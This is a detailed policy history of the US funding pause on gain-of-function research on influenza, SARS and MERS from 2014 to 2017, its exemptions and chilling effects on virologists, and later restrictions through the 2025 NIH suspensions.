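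Scientists could still apply for new grants. Reviewers who noticed an experiment that might fall under the pause recorded it in a note that did not affect the proposal's score. NIH staff then decided whether the experiment met the definition and could ask the scientist to redirect the money to experiments outside the pause.

A scientist who thought the work could not wait could ask for an exception. The request went first to the official who managed the grant or contract. If agency staff thought the experiment might qualify, they passed the request to the agency head, who had to find in writing that the work was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently". Even necessary research did not qualify if it could wait for the new policy, which the government planned to finish within a year.

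NIH initially identified 18 projects that might include such experiments and wrote to the scientists in charge. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, compared those 18 grants and contracts with the 1,008 grants that NIH's infectious disease institute had issued in fiscal 2013. The 18 equaled less than 2% of that number, and the real share was smaller because the institute was also still paying for grants from earlier years. Although the pause covered few projects, Mark Denison, who studied coronaviruses at Vanderbilt University, reminded the board that it could seriously harm each of the laboratories affected.

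### What virologists told the biosecurity board

The NSABB met on 22 October, five days after the announcement and for the first time in two years. Scientists brought examples of work they thought the government had not meant to stop. The minutes record much of the argument (NSABB, 2014).

Stacey Schultz-Cherry worked at a centre in Memphis that helped the World Health Organization choose flu strains for vaccines. She said the White House hoped the pause would not affect seasonal vaccines, but it covered studies of how flu viruses escape the immunity that a vaccine provides. Researchers needed those studies to build better vaccines and to understand why one common type of seasonal flu changed so fast. She also feared that flu surveillance around the world might stop while scientists asked their funders whether the pause covered it.

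Bill Sheridan, chief medical officer of the drug company BioCryst, raised a similar problem with antiviral drugs. Before regulators approve one, its developers have to find out how a virus might become resistant to it, which can mean producing resistant viruses in the laboratory. If officials classed those tests as gain-of-function research and halted them, he said, nobody could develop an antiviral under the existing rules. His company had an obvious interest in the tests being allowed, but the announcement did not mention drug resistance, so he could not tell from it whether they were.

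MERS was still infecting people in the Middle East, and scientists had no good small animal that fell ill with it, which they needed to test treatments. Kanta Subbarao of NIH said that the pause would halt her laboratory's work with mice. This research could fall under the pause because a virus that makes mice sicker is more harmful to a mammal, even if it spreads no more easily, but it had little to do with the fear of an airborne pandemic. Matt Frieman of the University of Maryland added that no laboratory was then using an animal model of how SARS or MERS spreads. By late November, NIH was treating such animal models as possible exceptions.

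Kawaoka described an H5N1 virus, produced in his laboratory, that grew much better than the natural one. This could help manufacturers make enough vaccine, but the virus was also slightly more harmful to mice, and he had suspended the work.

Much of the confusion came from the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Flu viruses mutate constantly, and Casadevall complained that the government had not defined how likely a dangerous change had to be. In Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, he called the plan "a knee-jerk reaction". Dennis Dixon, an NIH official, told the board that greater transmissibility was easy to identify but greater harmfulness was harder.

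At the board's November meeting, Michael Shaw of CDC said that an internal panel had reviewed the agency's projects on vaccine development and antiviral resistance and decided that the pause did not apply to them. These were the two subjects that Schultz-Cherry and Sheridan had worried about. CDC's experiments may have differed from theirs, but the decision suggests that officials could read the pause's wording narrowly.

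University scientists had to ask the official who managed their grant to make that decision. Kenneth Berns, a board member, warned that some officials would hesitate to allow anything questionable. An official might face an inquiry for approving a dangerous experiment, but would probably only annoy a scientist by blocking a harmless one. This could produce a chilling effect even if no scientist was afraid. Casadevall expected scientists to react too. He said research could not shut and reopen like a factory, and that some people would leave the field or drop their studies.

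The government tried to clear up some of this within weeks. According to the board's November minutes (NSABB, 2014), NIH had written again to the scientists who received the original letters, explaining that it did not intend to stop surveillance or routine study of natural viruses. The board still voted 20 to 1 to send the government a statement of concerns, asking it to clarify the pause's scope and decide on exceptions faster.

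### The case for pausing

Supporters of the pause conceded part of this. At the October meeting, Lipsitch called halting surveillance an overreach. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh's medical system, said the government should narrow the definition if it covered surveillance and antiviral development. Both wanted the pause to focus on new strains that were dangerous and could spread between people.

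They thought a pause was proportionate for those strains. Lipsitch offered the board a rough calculation. He used CDC records to estimate a 0.2% chance that a year's work in one high-containment laboratory would infect someone. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a flu-like virus would then spread. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 that a year of such work would start a pandemic.

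To estimate the deaths, he multiplied the world's 7 billion people by the share a pandemic might infect (24% to 38%) and the share of those it might kill (1% to 60%). The minutes report a result of 2 million to 140 million deaths, but these inputs produce about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Multiplying the recalculated range by the chance of a pandemic gives an average of roughly 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

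The inputs are open to challenge. The highest figure depends on an altered virus spreading like pandemic flu and still killing as large a share of the people it infected as H5N1 did. Vaccinating laboratory staff would reduce the risk, though Lipsitch argued that the toll would remain significant even if precautions prevented 99% of transmissions. Stephen Eubank, who modelled epidemics at Virginia Tech, asked whether one extra pandemic every 10,000 years mattered if natural pandemics occurred about every 30 years. But one every 10,000 years was Lipsitch's lowest estimate, for a single laboratory. At his highest estimate, ten laboratories would together cause about one pandemic a century.

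A range as wide as Lipsitch's supports the argument for assessing the risk before funding more of the research, but it is weaker evidence that an assessment would settle anything. Casadevall thought no number would end the debate, and that opponents of the research wanted a calculation because they expected it to favour them.

The two sides also disagreed about what the world would lose without these experiments. Lipsitch said that nobody was proposing to do nothing about flu. He wanted the government to compare a research programme that included the experiments with one that spent the same money on safer work, such as surveillance and vaccines effective against many strains. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research told the board that every vaccine manufacturer that replied to his organisation's poll saw no advantage in gain-of-function research for developing vaccines, but he did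 not say how many had replied. His evidence doesn't contradict Schultz-Cherry's, because manufacturers could have no use for new pandemic strains and still depend on studies of how seasonal flu escapes vaccines.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Vagueness and costs of the pause on gain-of-function (GOF) experiments*, objected that the government had stopped the work "before a meaningful discussion" and that such research already received an extra government review. The special HHS framework for that review covered H5N1 and H7N9 studies, but not seasonal flu, SARS or MERS. Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office told the NSABB that the pause had drawbacks, but that the risks exposed by the laboratory accidents counterbalanced them.

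In Scientific American's report on the announcement, Kawaoka hoped that important research would not be "delayed indefinitely", and he had some reason to worry. *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*, published in Scientific American while the government's review was still under way, argued that some experiments were too dangerous to justify. The claim that the pause was proportionate also depended partly on its brevity. The government had allowed six months for advice and three more to write a policy, but HHS did not issue the framework that replaced the pause until December 2017, more than three years after the announcement.

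## What the pause did to virus research, 2014–2019

The pause stopped about 20 federally funded projects, and NIH later exempted nearly half of them. NIH initially listed 18, and the Congressional Research Service counted at least 14 institutions that had received NIH's letters about the pause. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins told reporters that it had halted 21 studies and that NIH had eventually funded 10 of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH had expected its initial count to change as it examined each project. Collins may also have been counting studies, whereas NIH had counted grants in its letters.

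Most of the exemptions came quickly. By 18 December 2014, two months after the announcement, NIH had exempted five studies that used MERS in mice and two flu studies. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, also reported that NIH had not yet refused any request. If Collins's 10 exemptions include those seven, NIH exempted only three more studies in the next three years. The other 11 studies remained paused.

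The pause affected a few laboratories much more than these totals suggest. Ralph Baric ran one of the world's leading coronavirus groups at the University of North Carolina (UNC), and he immediately saw that the pause would affect most of its projects. WFDD's *How Tilt Toward Safety Stopped Scientists Virus Research* reported that his group had also produced animal models, antibodies and mutant strains that coronavirus laboratories around the country used. Stopping his work could therefore also delay researchers who had not received letters.

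### The MERS mouse experiments

By late 2014 MERS had infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them. Baric and Matt Frieman were altering the virus to make mice ill, so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs on the animals. NIH asked both scientists to stop.

NIH's reason was that a virus that became more harmful in one mammal might also become more harmful in people. Baric thought this was wrong for MERS. He said that mice do not sneeze, so they do not pass the virus through the air, and that a virus adapted to mice becomes less able to infect human cells. He knew of no laboratory that was trying to make SARS or MERS spread more easily.

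David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who objected to creating large new risks in the laboratory, thought the government was right to include the two coronaviruses in the pause because they were so close to being pandemic viruses. He worried most about an experiment that would let them spread easily between people, which Baric was not doing.

The disagreement did not last long. In mid-December researchers defended the mouse work at a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences. They convinced Tom Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, who told NPR that ending the moratorium on coronavirus work seemed "reasonable and prudent". The day after the meeting, NIH told Frieman and others that they could continue (NPR, *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned*, 2014).

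In this case, the restriction clearly stopped protective research that even some of its supporters did not want to stop. The damage was small because the exemption process worked. In November 2016 Baric's group published the first animal model to reproduce the MERS symptoms seen in human patients, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *UNC researchers create first model of MERS-CoV virus in mouse populations* (2016). The stop had lasted two months out of more than two years.

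But these researchers had unusual advantages. Patients were dying of MERS, so it was fairly easy to argue that the work was "urgently necessary", as an exemption required. There were few such projects, well-known scientists ran some of them, and a public meeting gave them a chance to persuade a critic. NIH had given researchers about 90 days to submit material, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), but decided these cases sooner. A less prominent scientist preparing for a virus that had not yet infected anyone would have found it harder to justify an exemption.

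### The bird flu work that stayed stopped

Ron Fouchier received stop-work orders from NIH in October 2014, although his laboratory was in the Netherlands. He asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue the others, but did not apply for an exemption. In December 2017 he said that his NIH-funded research had been "on hold for several years now", according to KAXE's *NIH Lifts Ban on Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). He hoped to resubmit proposals on H5 and H7 bird flu that NIH had approved before the pause.

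Nobody knows whether NIH would have exempted him if he had asked. He may have expected a refusal, because his research was meant to help health officials recognise a future pandemic strain, which is less urgent than treating people who are already ill.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin kept working during the pause. His group used a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu's polymerase, the enzyme that copies the virus's genes, work in mammalian cells. But the researchers did not put the mutations into a live virus to see whether it multiplied faster. Kawaoka planned to propose that experiment once the pause ended.

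Both men's delays were direct effects, since a funder had stopped the work. A count of papers could miss such an effect. Kawaoka's group, for example, could still publish on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and the count would not show that one kind of experiment was missing.

Some of the stopped work may never have resumed. On the day NIH lifted the pause, officials still had not decided what to do with a handful of the flu and MERS studies, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* noted that the decision might have come too late for some researchers, whose projects were already out of date.

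### How the pause ended

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The firm's report, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), ran to about 1,000 pages and considered accidents, deliberate attacks on laboratories, misuse of published results, and benefits. Fouchier had doubted from the start that numbers would settle the matter, and predicted that the answer would still be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

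NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, according to NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015). It concluded that a few projects might be clearly necessary or clearly too dangerous, but most would be harder to judge. That favoured reviewing projects individually over banning or allowing them all.

The NSABB, the government's biosecurity board, discussed a draft of its advice in January 2016. It took the draft to a symposium at the National Academies in March and then revised it, according to its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). The board met on 24 May to finalise the text. It advised the government to lift the pause once it had a system of oversight for the riskiest experiments.

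An editorial from that spring, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016), expressed concern about what would happen next. In June 2007, the board had approved an earlier framework for research that someone could misuse, but the government produced no policy for almost five years, until the H5N1 papers forced it to act. No experiments were on hold during that wait. The editorial also raised the possibility that the presidential election would cause another delay.

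The delay was shorter this time but still lasted a year and a half. The White House told departments how to set up their reviews in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. HHS published its own framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH restored funding the same day through its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The framework applied to a narrower set of experiments than the pause had. It required special review of research on an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The board had proposed almost the same test. A MERS virus that made mice sicker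 but spread no better between people would probably not have met this definition, so the framework removed the main cause of the trouble in 2014.

If a project met the definition, scientists outside the government's funding offices first judged its scientific quality. A group of senior HHS officials then advised on whether NIH should pay for it, using eight criteria:

- The research is scientifically sound.
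- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
- The researchers will communicate their results responsibly.
- The type of funding allows the government to keep overseeing the work.
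- The research is ethically justifiable.

Collins did not consider this "a particularly significant change", because NIH had already been assessing and funding some of these studies during the pause. Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist who had wanted the pause, called the change "a small step forward" but thought the requirement about safer methods was close to useless. If a scientist asks whether one particular flu strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always meet the requirement. Lipsitch objected that the answer is not very useful, since every natural strain is different.

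Inglesby told CIDRAP that he liked the review by senior officials but would have preferred to see it working before the pause ended (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). He also objected to the exemption for surveillance work, because calling a project surveillance does not make a new strain safer. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, complained that nothing required the benefits to outweigh the risks.

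HHS reviewers approved H5N1 projects from both Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, and the work was ready to restart in early 2019, more than four years after the pause began. HHS reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. Michael Imperiale, the former board member, later said in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* that there had been "very, very few examples" of such studies.

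It's hard to know why the number was so small. Scientists may never have wanted to do many of these experiments, and the narrow definition excluded most of the rest. But a virologist who expected a long review and bad publicity could also have designed a project to stay outside the definition, or not proposed it at all, and HHS had no way to count projects that were never proposed.

### What scientists feared

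The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from Gryphon's interviews for its study. Gryphon spoke to 86 people, including virologists at every career stage, scientists in other fields, and representatives of government and industry. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) summarises what interviewees said about the controversy's effects on research.

Some virologists said they intended to stay in the field whatever the government decided. Many others said the debate and the pause had made them much less keen to study flu viruses and coronaviruses at all, even in ways the pause did not restrict. Both groups included senior scientists, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students.

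| What interviewees reported | Kind of effect |
|---|---|
| Researchers could not do experiments that would have made their studies more rigorous | Direct |
| Journal reviewers asked for experiments that the pause had stopped, which delayed papers | Direct |
| Several institutions read the definition cautiously and probably stopped some projects unnecessarily | Chilling, or simple confusion |
| Heads of laboratories kept trainees off gain-of-function projects in case of another pause | Chilling |
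| A biotechnology company stopped even studies of kinds that the government had exempted | Chilling |
| Several postdoctoral researchers were strongly considering jobs abroad | Displacement, if they went |

The biotechnology company is the clearest example of the effect of stigma. One interviewee, who was developing a treatment with the company, said that worries about public relations had led it to stop every study that outsiders might see as gain-of-function research. An exemption could protect a project's federal funding but not the company's reputation. This is one scientist's account of a partner's decision, and Gryphon did not name the company or report its side.

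Most of the other fears were about money and careers. A long stop can ruin a doctoral student's project or leave a postdoctoral researcher with nothing to show an employer. A small laboratory with a single line of research might close because, unlike a large one, it can't move people to other work. Young researchers also feared that universities would prefer to hire people from less controversial fields. Gryphon did not interview anyone on a hiring committee, so it could not check whether universities did.

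These scientists were therefore responding to what the government might do next, like the stem cell researchers who delayed their plans during the Sherley lawsuit. They also told Gryphon that scientific and popular media had demonised their work and that this was demoralising. Many colleagues had stayed out of the argument, apparently for fear of drawing attention to their own research.

Gryphon also reported signs that people were already avoiding the field. Several institutions had seen their numbers of trainees fall since 2012. The manager of one high-containment laboratory used to spend 70% of her time training new researchers, but only about 5% by the time of her interview. The pause began in 2014, so it can't be the only cause of a decline that began in 2012. The controversy over the H5N1 papers could explain the earlier start, and so could the heavy paperwork already required for work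 with dangerous pathogens. Several young scientists told Gryphon that this paperwork was reason enough to choose other research when they set up their own laboratories.

A small poll suggests the same. Soon after the pause began, Pfeiffer asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their plans (*Is the Debate and “Pause” on Experiments That Alter Pathogens*, 2015). More than a quarter said they were less likely to work on influenza, SARS or MERS, and 5% said they were more likely. Half had not changed their plans, and about 15% did not intend to study viruses anyway.

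The poll was informal, and people upset by the pause may have been more likely to answer it. It also measured intentions in the first few months, when nobody knew how long the pause would last or which projects NIH would release. Gryphon conducted its interviews to gather evidence for the board that would advise on the new policy, so virologists who wanted a lenient policy had a reason to emphasise the harm. Meyer and Casagrande mostly wrote "many" or "several" instead of giving numbers.

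Neither source tracked what people did over time, or compared them with young scientists in a similar field that had no controversy. The evidence is good enough to show that the pause discouraged people from work it did not cover, but not to estimate how many left or how much research was lost as a result.

### Whether the research moved abroad

*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that the pause did not bind other countries, where much of this research takes place. As the pause continued, some American scientists wondered whether foreign laboratories would take over the work.

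The pause stopped Fouchier's work even though his laboratory was in Rotterdam, because NIH funded it. He would have needed another funder to continue, and his 2017 statement suggests that much of the work had waited. His is only one laboratory, but it was the most obvious place for the research to continue.

The largest count of gain-of-function research comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) wanted to find every English-language paper since 2000 in which scientists had made a pathogen better or worse at causing disease. They could not read millions of abstracts, and the subject labels in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, did not reliably identify this research.

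The researchers began with 159,227 papers on animals and infections. They wrote 201 simple rules, such as treating the word "recombinant" as a sign that a paper was relevant, and used the results to train a program to sort the papers. The program found about 80% of the relevant papers, but experts who checked a sample of its choices judged that only 58% met the definition. The experts then examined 488 relevant papers in detail.

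Schuerger and colleagues estimated that about 7,000 such papers were published between 2000 and mid-2022. Scientists at American institutions contributed to about 53% of them and scientists at Chinese institutions to about 21%. These shares overlap because many papers had authors in several countries, and Americans collaborated with Chinese scientists more often than with scientists from any other country.

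The study also found that experiments that strengthen a pathogen are hard to separate from those that weaken it. About 29% of the papers reported both results. In one example, scientists altered a fungus to learn how it resists drugs, and some of the new strains grew faster in mice while others did not grow at all. Scientists often cannot predict which result they will get, so a rule against experiments that might strengthen a pathogen can also stop some that would have weakened it. Nearly twice as many papers reported weakening a pathogen as strengthening one, and 35% of those that reported only weakening were about vaccines.

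None of this shows whether research left the United States after 2014, because CSET published totals for the whole period, not shares for individual years. China's 21% share could reflect steady growth since 2000 or a sudden jump during the pause. The study also included every kind of pathogen. Nearly a third of the papers concerned bacteria, which the pause did not cover, and only 2% involved infecting ferrets.

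Even yearly figures might not have revealed the pause's effect. If the 7,000 papers were spread evenly, there would be about 310 a year, about 165 of them with an American author. If each of the 11 studies that stayed stopped would have produced two papers a year, losing those papers would reduce the American share from 53% to a little under 50%. CSET's experts read about 22 papers for each year of the period, far too few to detect a change that small. A useful test would have to cover only influenza, SARS and MERS, and separate the kinds of experiment that the pause stopped from the rest.

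Several of the postdoctoral researchers Gryphon interviewed were thinking of leaving the country, but the interviews took place too early to show whether they did. Like Levine's survey of stem cell scientists, the interviews recorded an interest in moving, which is much weaker evidence than an actual move.

### The dispute over Wuhan

The best-known dispute over American funding of foreign virus research concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study how bat coronaviruses might infect people, and it paid the Wuhan institute to do some of the work. The grant later became a political issue because the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. Nobody has conclusively established whether the pandemic started with a laboratory accident or an infected animal.

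On 28 May 2016, NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, told EcoHealth that the grant might include research covered by the pause. Its letter singled out the aim of testing predictions about how coronaviruses pass between species (NIAID, 2016). EcoHealth answered that the altered viruses would be based on a bat virus that had never been shown to infect people. That July, NIAID accepted that the pause did not apply, but it required the researchers to stop and report to it if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

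In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this as promptly as the grant required. EcoHealth said it had reported the result. NIH also said the viruses in the study were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

People who call this gain-of-function research have a reasonable case under the ordinary meaning of the phrase, since the altered virus made mice sicker. NIH officials relied on the pause's narrower wording, which depended on what scientists could reasonably anticipate before an experiment, so both descriptions can be accurate. The separate dispute about oversight matters under either definition, because NIAID had relied on the researchers to tell it when something unexpected happened.

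The record gives little reason to think that the pause sent this work to Wuhan. The grant started on 1 June 2014, more than four months before the pause. Moving an NIH-funded experiment there would not have avoided the rule, which applied to NIH money in China just as it did in the Netherlands. Chinese scientists could have done similar experiments with their own government's money, with or without the pause.

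### What the stopped work was worth

How much the pause set back virus research depends on how useful the stopped experiments would have been. The H5N1 studies of 2012 are the main test of how useful such experiments are, because scientists have had years to use the results.

Supporters say health officials now know what to look for. An NIH spokesperson said this research showed which H5N1 mutations are a greater threat to people. Troy Sutton, a flu researcher at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the exact mutations matter less than what they do. Fouchier and Kawaoka found different ones, but the important changes were all in hemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. When a new H5N1 virus appears, Sutton says, scientists check that protein for such changes and prioritize viruses that have them for risk assessment and vaccine development.

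Lipsitch doubts that laboratory mutations are the ones that would appear in nature, where the virus faces different pressures. He told Undark that the H5N1 studies had provided nothing new that anyone could use to develop human treatments or vaccines. The Scientific American article that called for a permanent pause argued that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes in ways scientists barely understand, and that attempts to predict pandemics had never identified a dangerous strain before it spread.

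These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Sutton describes how scientists use the results, while Lipsitch asks whether using them has ever prevented anything. Health officials could check every new virus for the relevant mutations and still have no proof that this had made a difference, because no H5N1 pandemic has happened. The lack of proof does not show that there is no benefit, but it leaves supporters with a weak answer to someone who thinks the experiments themselves could start a pandemic.

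Scientists also disagree about the size of the danger. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, pointed out that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, so it seemed less deadly than the natural one. Imperiale agreed that a virus can become milder as it gains the ability to spread, but warned that scientists cannot count on this. Baric, who defends the research, acknowledges that the papers also made public a method for making flu more transmissible in ferrets.

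Readers who accept Lipsitch's view will count the three-year halt to Fouchier's experiments as a benefit of the pause, while those who accept Sutton's will count it as a loss. But Inglesby and Baric agreed that the MERS mouse work was valuable, so almost everyone can count its two-month delay as a loss.

The scientists who avoided the field altogether are probably a loss on either view, because the safer research that Lipsitch favoured also needs people who can handle influenza viruses and coronaviruses. People with those skills told Gryphon they were thinking of leaving, and students who chose another subject because of the controversy would not be available for the safer projects either.

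The pause also did little to make safer methods easier to use. Many virologists told Gryphon they would like to work with weakened strains or with related viruses that are less dangerous to people, but they often did not know whether the results would apply to the dangerous virus. Finding out would require studies comparing the two, which researchers said were extremely difficult to fund or publish because reviewers did not consider them ground-breaking.

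## Pathogen research from the pandemic to the 2026 funding ban

The federal rules for funding the riskiest virus experiments hardly changed between December 2017 and May 2025. But the politics of this research shifted greatly because many politicians and some scientists suspected that COVID-19 had escaped from the Wuhan laboratory that had received NIH money. Suspicion also fell on virologists with no connection to Wuhan. Because stigma grew for most of this period without a change in the formal rules, its effects are easier to see than during the 2014 pause.

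### Troy Sutton's bird flu proposal

In 2018 Troy Sutton, a flu researcher at Penn State, asked NIH to fund a study of H7N9. This bird flu virus had infected nearly 1,600 people since 2013 and killed about 600, although human cases had dwindled after China vaccinated its chickens in 2017. H7N9 spread poorly between people and was expected to spread poorly between ferrets, but Sutton had seen it pass between ferrets in neighbouring cages and pick up mutations on the way. To find out whether those mutations helped the virus spread or had appeared by chance, he proposed putting them into the virus and testing it in ferrets. If they helped it spread, health officials could watch for them in wild viruses.

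According to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2023, a panel of scientists recommended the study for funding. It then became the third project to go before the HHS review committee, after Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. Sutton could technically have avoided that review, but he made sure it took place. The committee asked about his training, equipment and screening of workers. Sutton said the committee was satisfied in February 2020 that the project could go ahead once he had clarified a few points.

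Sutton sent the clarifications that summer. His main contact at NIH then told him by phone that the agency would not fund the ferret experiments and encouraged him to study the virus another way. He recalled that they "weren't comfortable funding it" and had mentioned the controversy in the news. Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, said that the proposal had needed more reviews and arrived near the end of the fiscal year, when officials had little time to decide.

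Erbelding's explanation would explain a delay better than it would explain advice to do different experiments. But Sutton's memory is the only evidence of what NIH said on the phone, and NIH could have had scientific reasons to refuse. Some scientists thought the study would reveal too little to justify its risk, because viruses behave differently in ferrets and in people. The committee could have raised the same objection in February, but it was satisfied.

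NIH's refusal was a direct effect, but no rule required it, and the proposal had passed the review the government had created for such cases. If Sutton's account is right, the stigma affected NIH officials, who were dealing with many requests from Congress and the public, rather than him. A survey of virologists' fears would miss a case like this, because the scientist was willing to go ahead.

In September 2021 NIH funded a safer version of Sutton's study, in which he put the mutations into a weakened virus and examined it in petri dishes. He told Undark that he had found mutations that changed the virus, but he still did not know whether they would help it spread between animals, which was his original question. A critic of the original plan could still call this a good outcome, since Sutton learned something without creating a more dangerous virus.

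Sutton then stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments. "The cost of dealing with the regulations is too high," he told the Times, explaining that long, unpredictable reviews made it difficult to keep his laboratory running. He said he welcomed oversight. Like Fred Gage, who cut back his stem cell research after 2001, he was responding more to a practical burden than to fear. Stigma had made that burden harder to predict, because a project could now pass every formal step and still fail.

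### A wider retreat

Nearly two dozen virologists told the Times that researchers across their profession were retreating from sensitive experiments. Some would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing money or damaging their careers. Several had stopped proposing such work because government reviews of the plans were long and secretive. Anice Lowen, a flu researcher at Emory University, said that scientists were backing away "just in anticipation of the delays and paperwork".

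One virologist said that university administrators had asked him to take his name off a study he had done with colleagues in China. No rule appears to have required this, so it is a fairly clear example of an institution acting out of fear. Removing his name would also make the damage harder to measure. Studies of stem cell research used shared authorship to track international collaboration, and that method would miss the American virologist's part in the project even though he had done the work.

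Another scientist wanted to add a mutation from highly contagious coronavirus variants to a weakened version of the 2020 virus. Viruses with that mutation were already making thousands of people ill every day. Health officials told him the proposal needed further review because it might be gain-of-function research, and more than a year later he was still waiting. Erbelding told the Times that the vetting process had not changed since 2017 and that a surge of proposals during the pandemic might have made it seem slower. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had halted research for up to six months during risk reviews, while their doctoral students needed results to graduate.

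The controversy also affected research that did not alter viruses. In autumn 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to work with laboratories around the world to collect unknown animal viruses. To avoid controversy, its scientists proposed no gain-of-function experiments and no work in China. Two Republican senators, Jim Risch and Lindsey Graham, nevertheless demanded details that November, and in February 2022 they told USAID to "immediately cease all work". The scientists cut the programme to fewer countries and agreed to inactivate viruses in the field, which would protect laboratory workers but prevent anyone from studying live samples.

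USAID cancelled the programme in summer 2023, before fieldwork had begun. Pablo Tsukayama, a microbiologist in Peru, had to dismiss four scientists and shelve plans to buy containment hoods and ventilation systems. But USAID had reasons to cancel besides the senators' anger. Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, had publicly doubted that scientists could identify future pandemic viruses, and Jason Matheny of the National Security Council worried that newly discovered viruses would help people make weapons.

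The evidence is weaker still in the case of Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIH who had planned to swap genes between variants of the mpox virus to see how this affected their deadliness. *Science* reported his plan in 2022, House Republicans investigated, and NIH told them that he had never carried it out. Moss did not respond to Undark's questions, and without knowing his reasons, we can't count this as a study that stigma stopped.

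Virologists also defended themselves publicly. In 2023 more than 100 of them signed a commentary in the *Journal of Virology* that listed useful gain-of-function research, including cancer treatments, microbes that clean up hazardous waste and hardier crops, as well as the bird flu studies and research on bat coronaviruses. The signatories acknowledged that such work could produce a dangerous pathogen, but said these experiments were rare and already regulated. They accused members of Congress who wanted more restrictions of feeding "an anti-science, fear-based movement". Many of the same virologists signed a second commentary in 2024, arguing that proposals for wider oversight were already having a chilling effect.

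Marc Lipsitch told Undark that these articles typically treated the problem as one for virologists to settle without the public, which he called "wildly inappropriate". He had also told the Times that he could not complain if legitimate political criticism influenced funding agencies, since they were spending taxpayers' money. On that view, some of the retreat is democratic control of research. The year-long wait over a weakened coronavirus is harder to defend that way, because nobody had decided to stop the work.

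The accounts from this period closely resemble what virologists told Gryphon Scientific during the pause, and they are no easier to quantify, partly because reporters sought scientists with a story to tell. By late 2024 NIH was funding no studies expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Since HHS had reviewed only three such projects by 2023, a fall to zero is weak evidence of lost research on its own. If much research was lost, most of it would have been among the larger group of experiments outside the 2017 definition.

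### The 2024 policy and the 2025 suspensions

In 2023 an expert panel called for sweeping changes to federal oversight, and the government issued a new policy in 2024. It combined the rules for "dual use research of concern", which could be misused to cause harm, with those for research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Like the earlier rules, it relied mainly on lists of agents and types of experiment. NIH published its notice on the policy on 10 January 2025, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). President Trump ordered a replacement in May, so universities had little time to learn the new system.

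Trump's executive order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was ready. NIH's June 2025 notice, as quoted by the University of Maine, defined this as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". NIH would terminate support for such projects in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. It also required all grant holders to review their current research.

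NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. The choice of tuberculosis surprised scientists, because the disease spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so few people expect it to cause a sudden dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least several more.

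With these suspensions, NIH stopped about twice as many projects as the 21 that Francis Collins counted under the 2014 pause. Besides this direct effect, the suspensions may have influenced scientists who kept their grants. The 2014 pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, so a tuberculosis researcher could ignore it, but after 2025 a researcher studying almost any disease had reason to wonder whether officials might stop the work.

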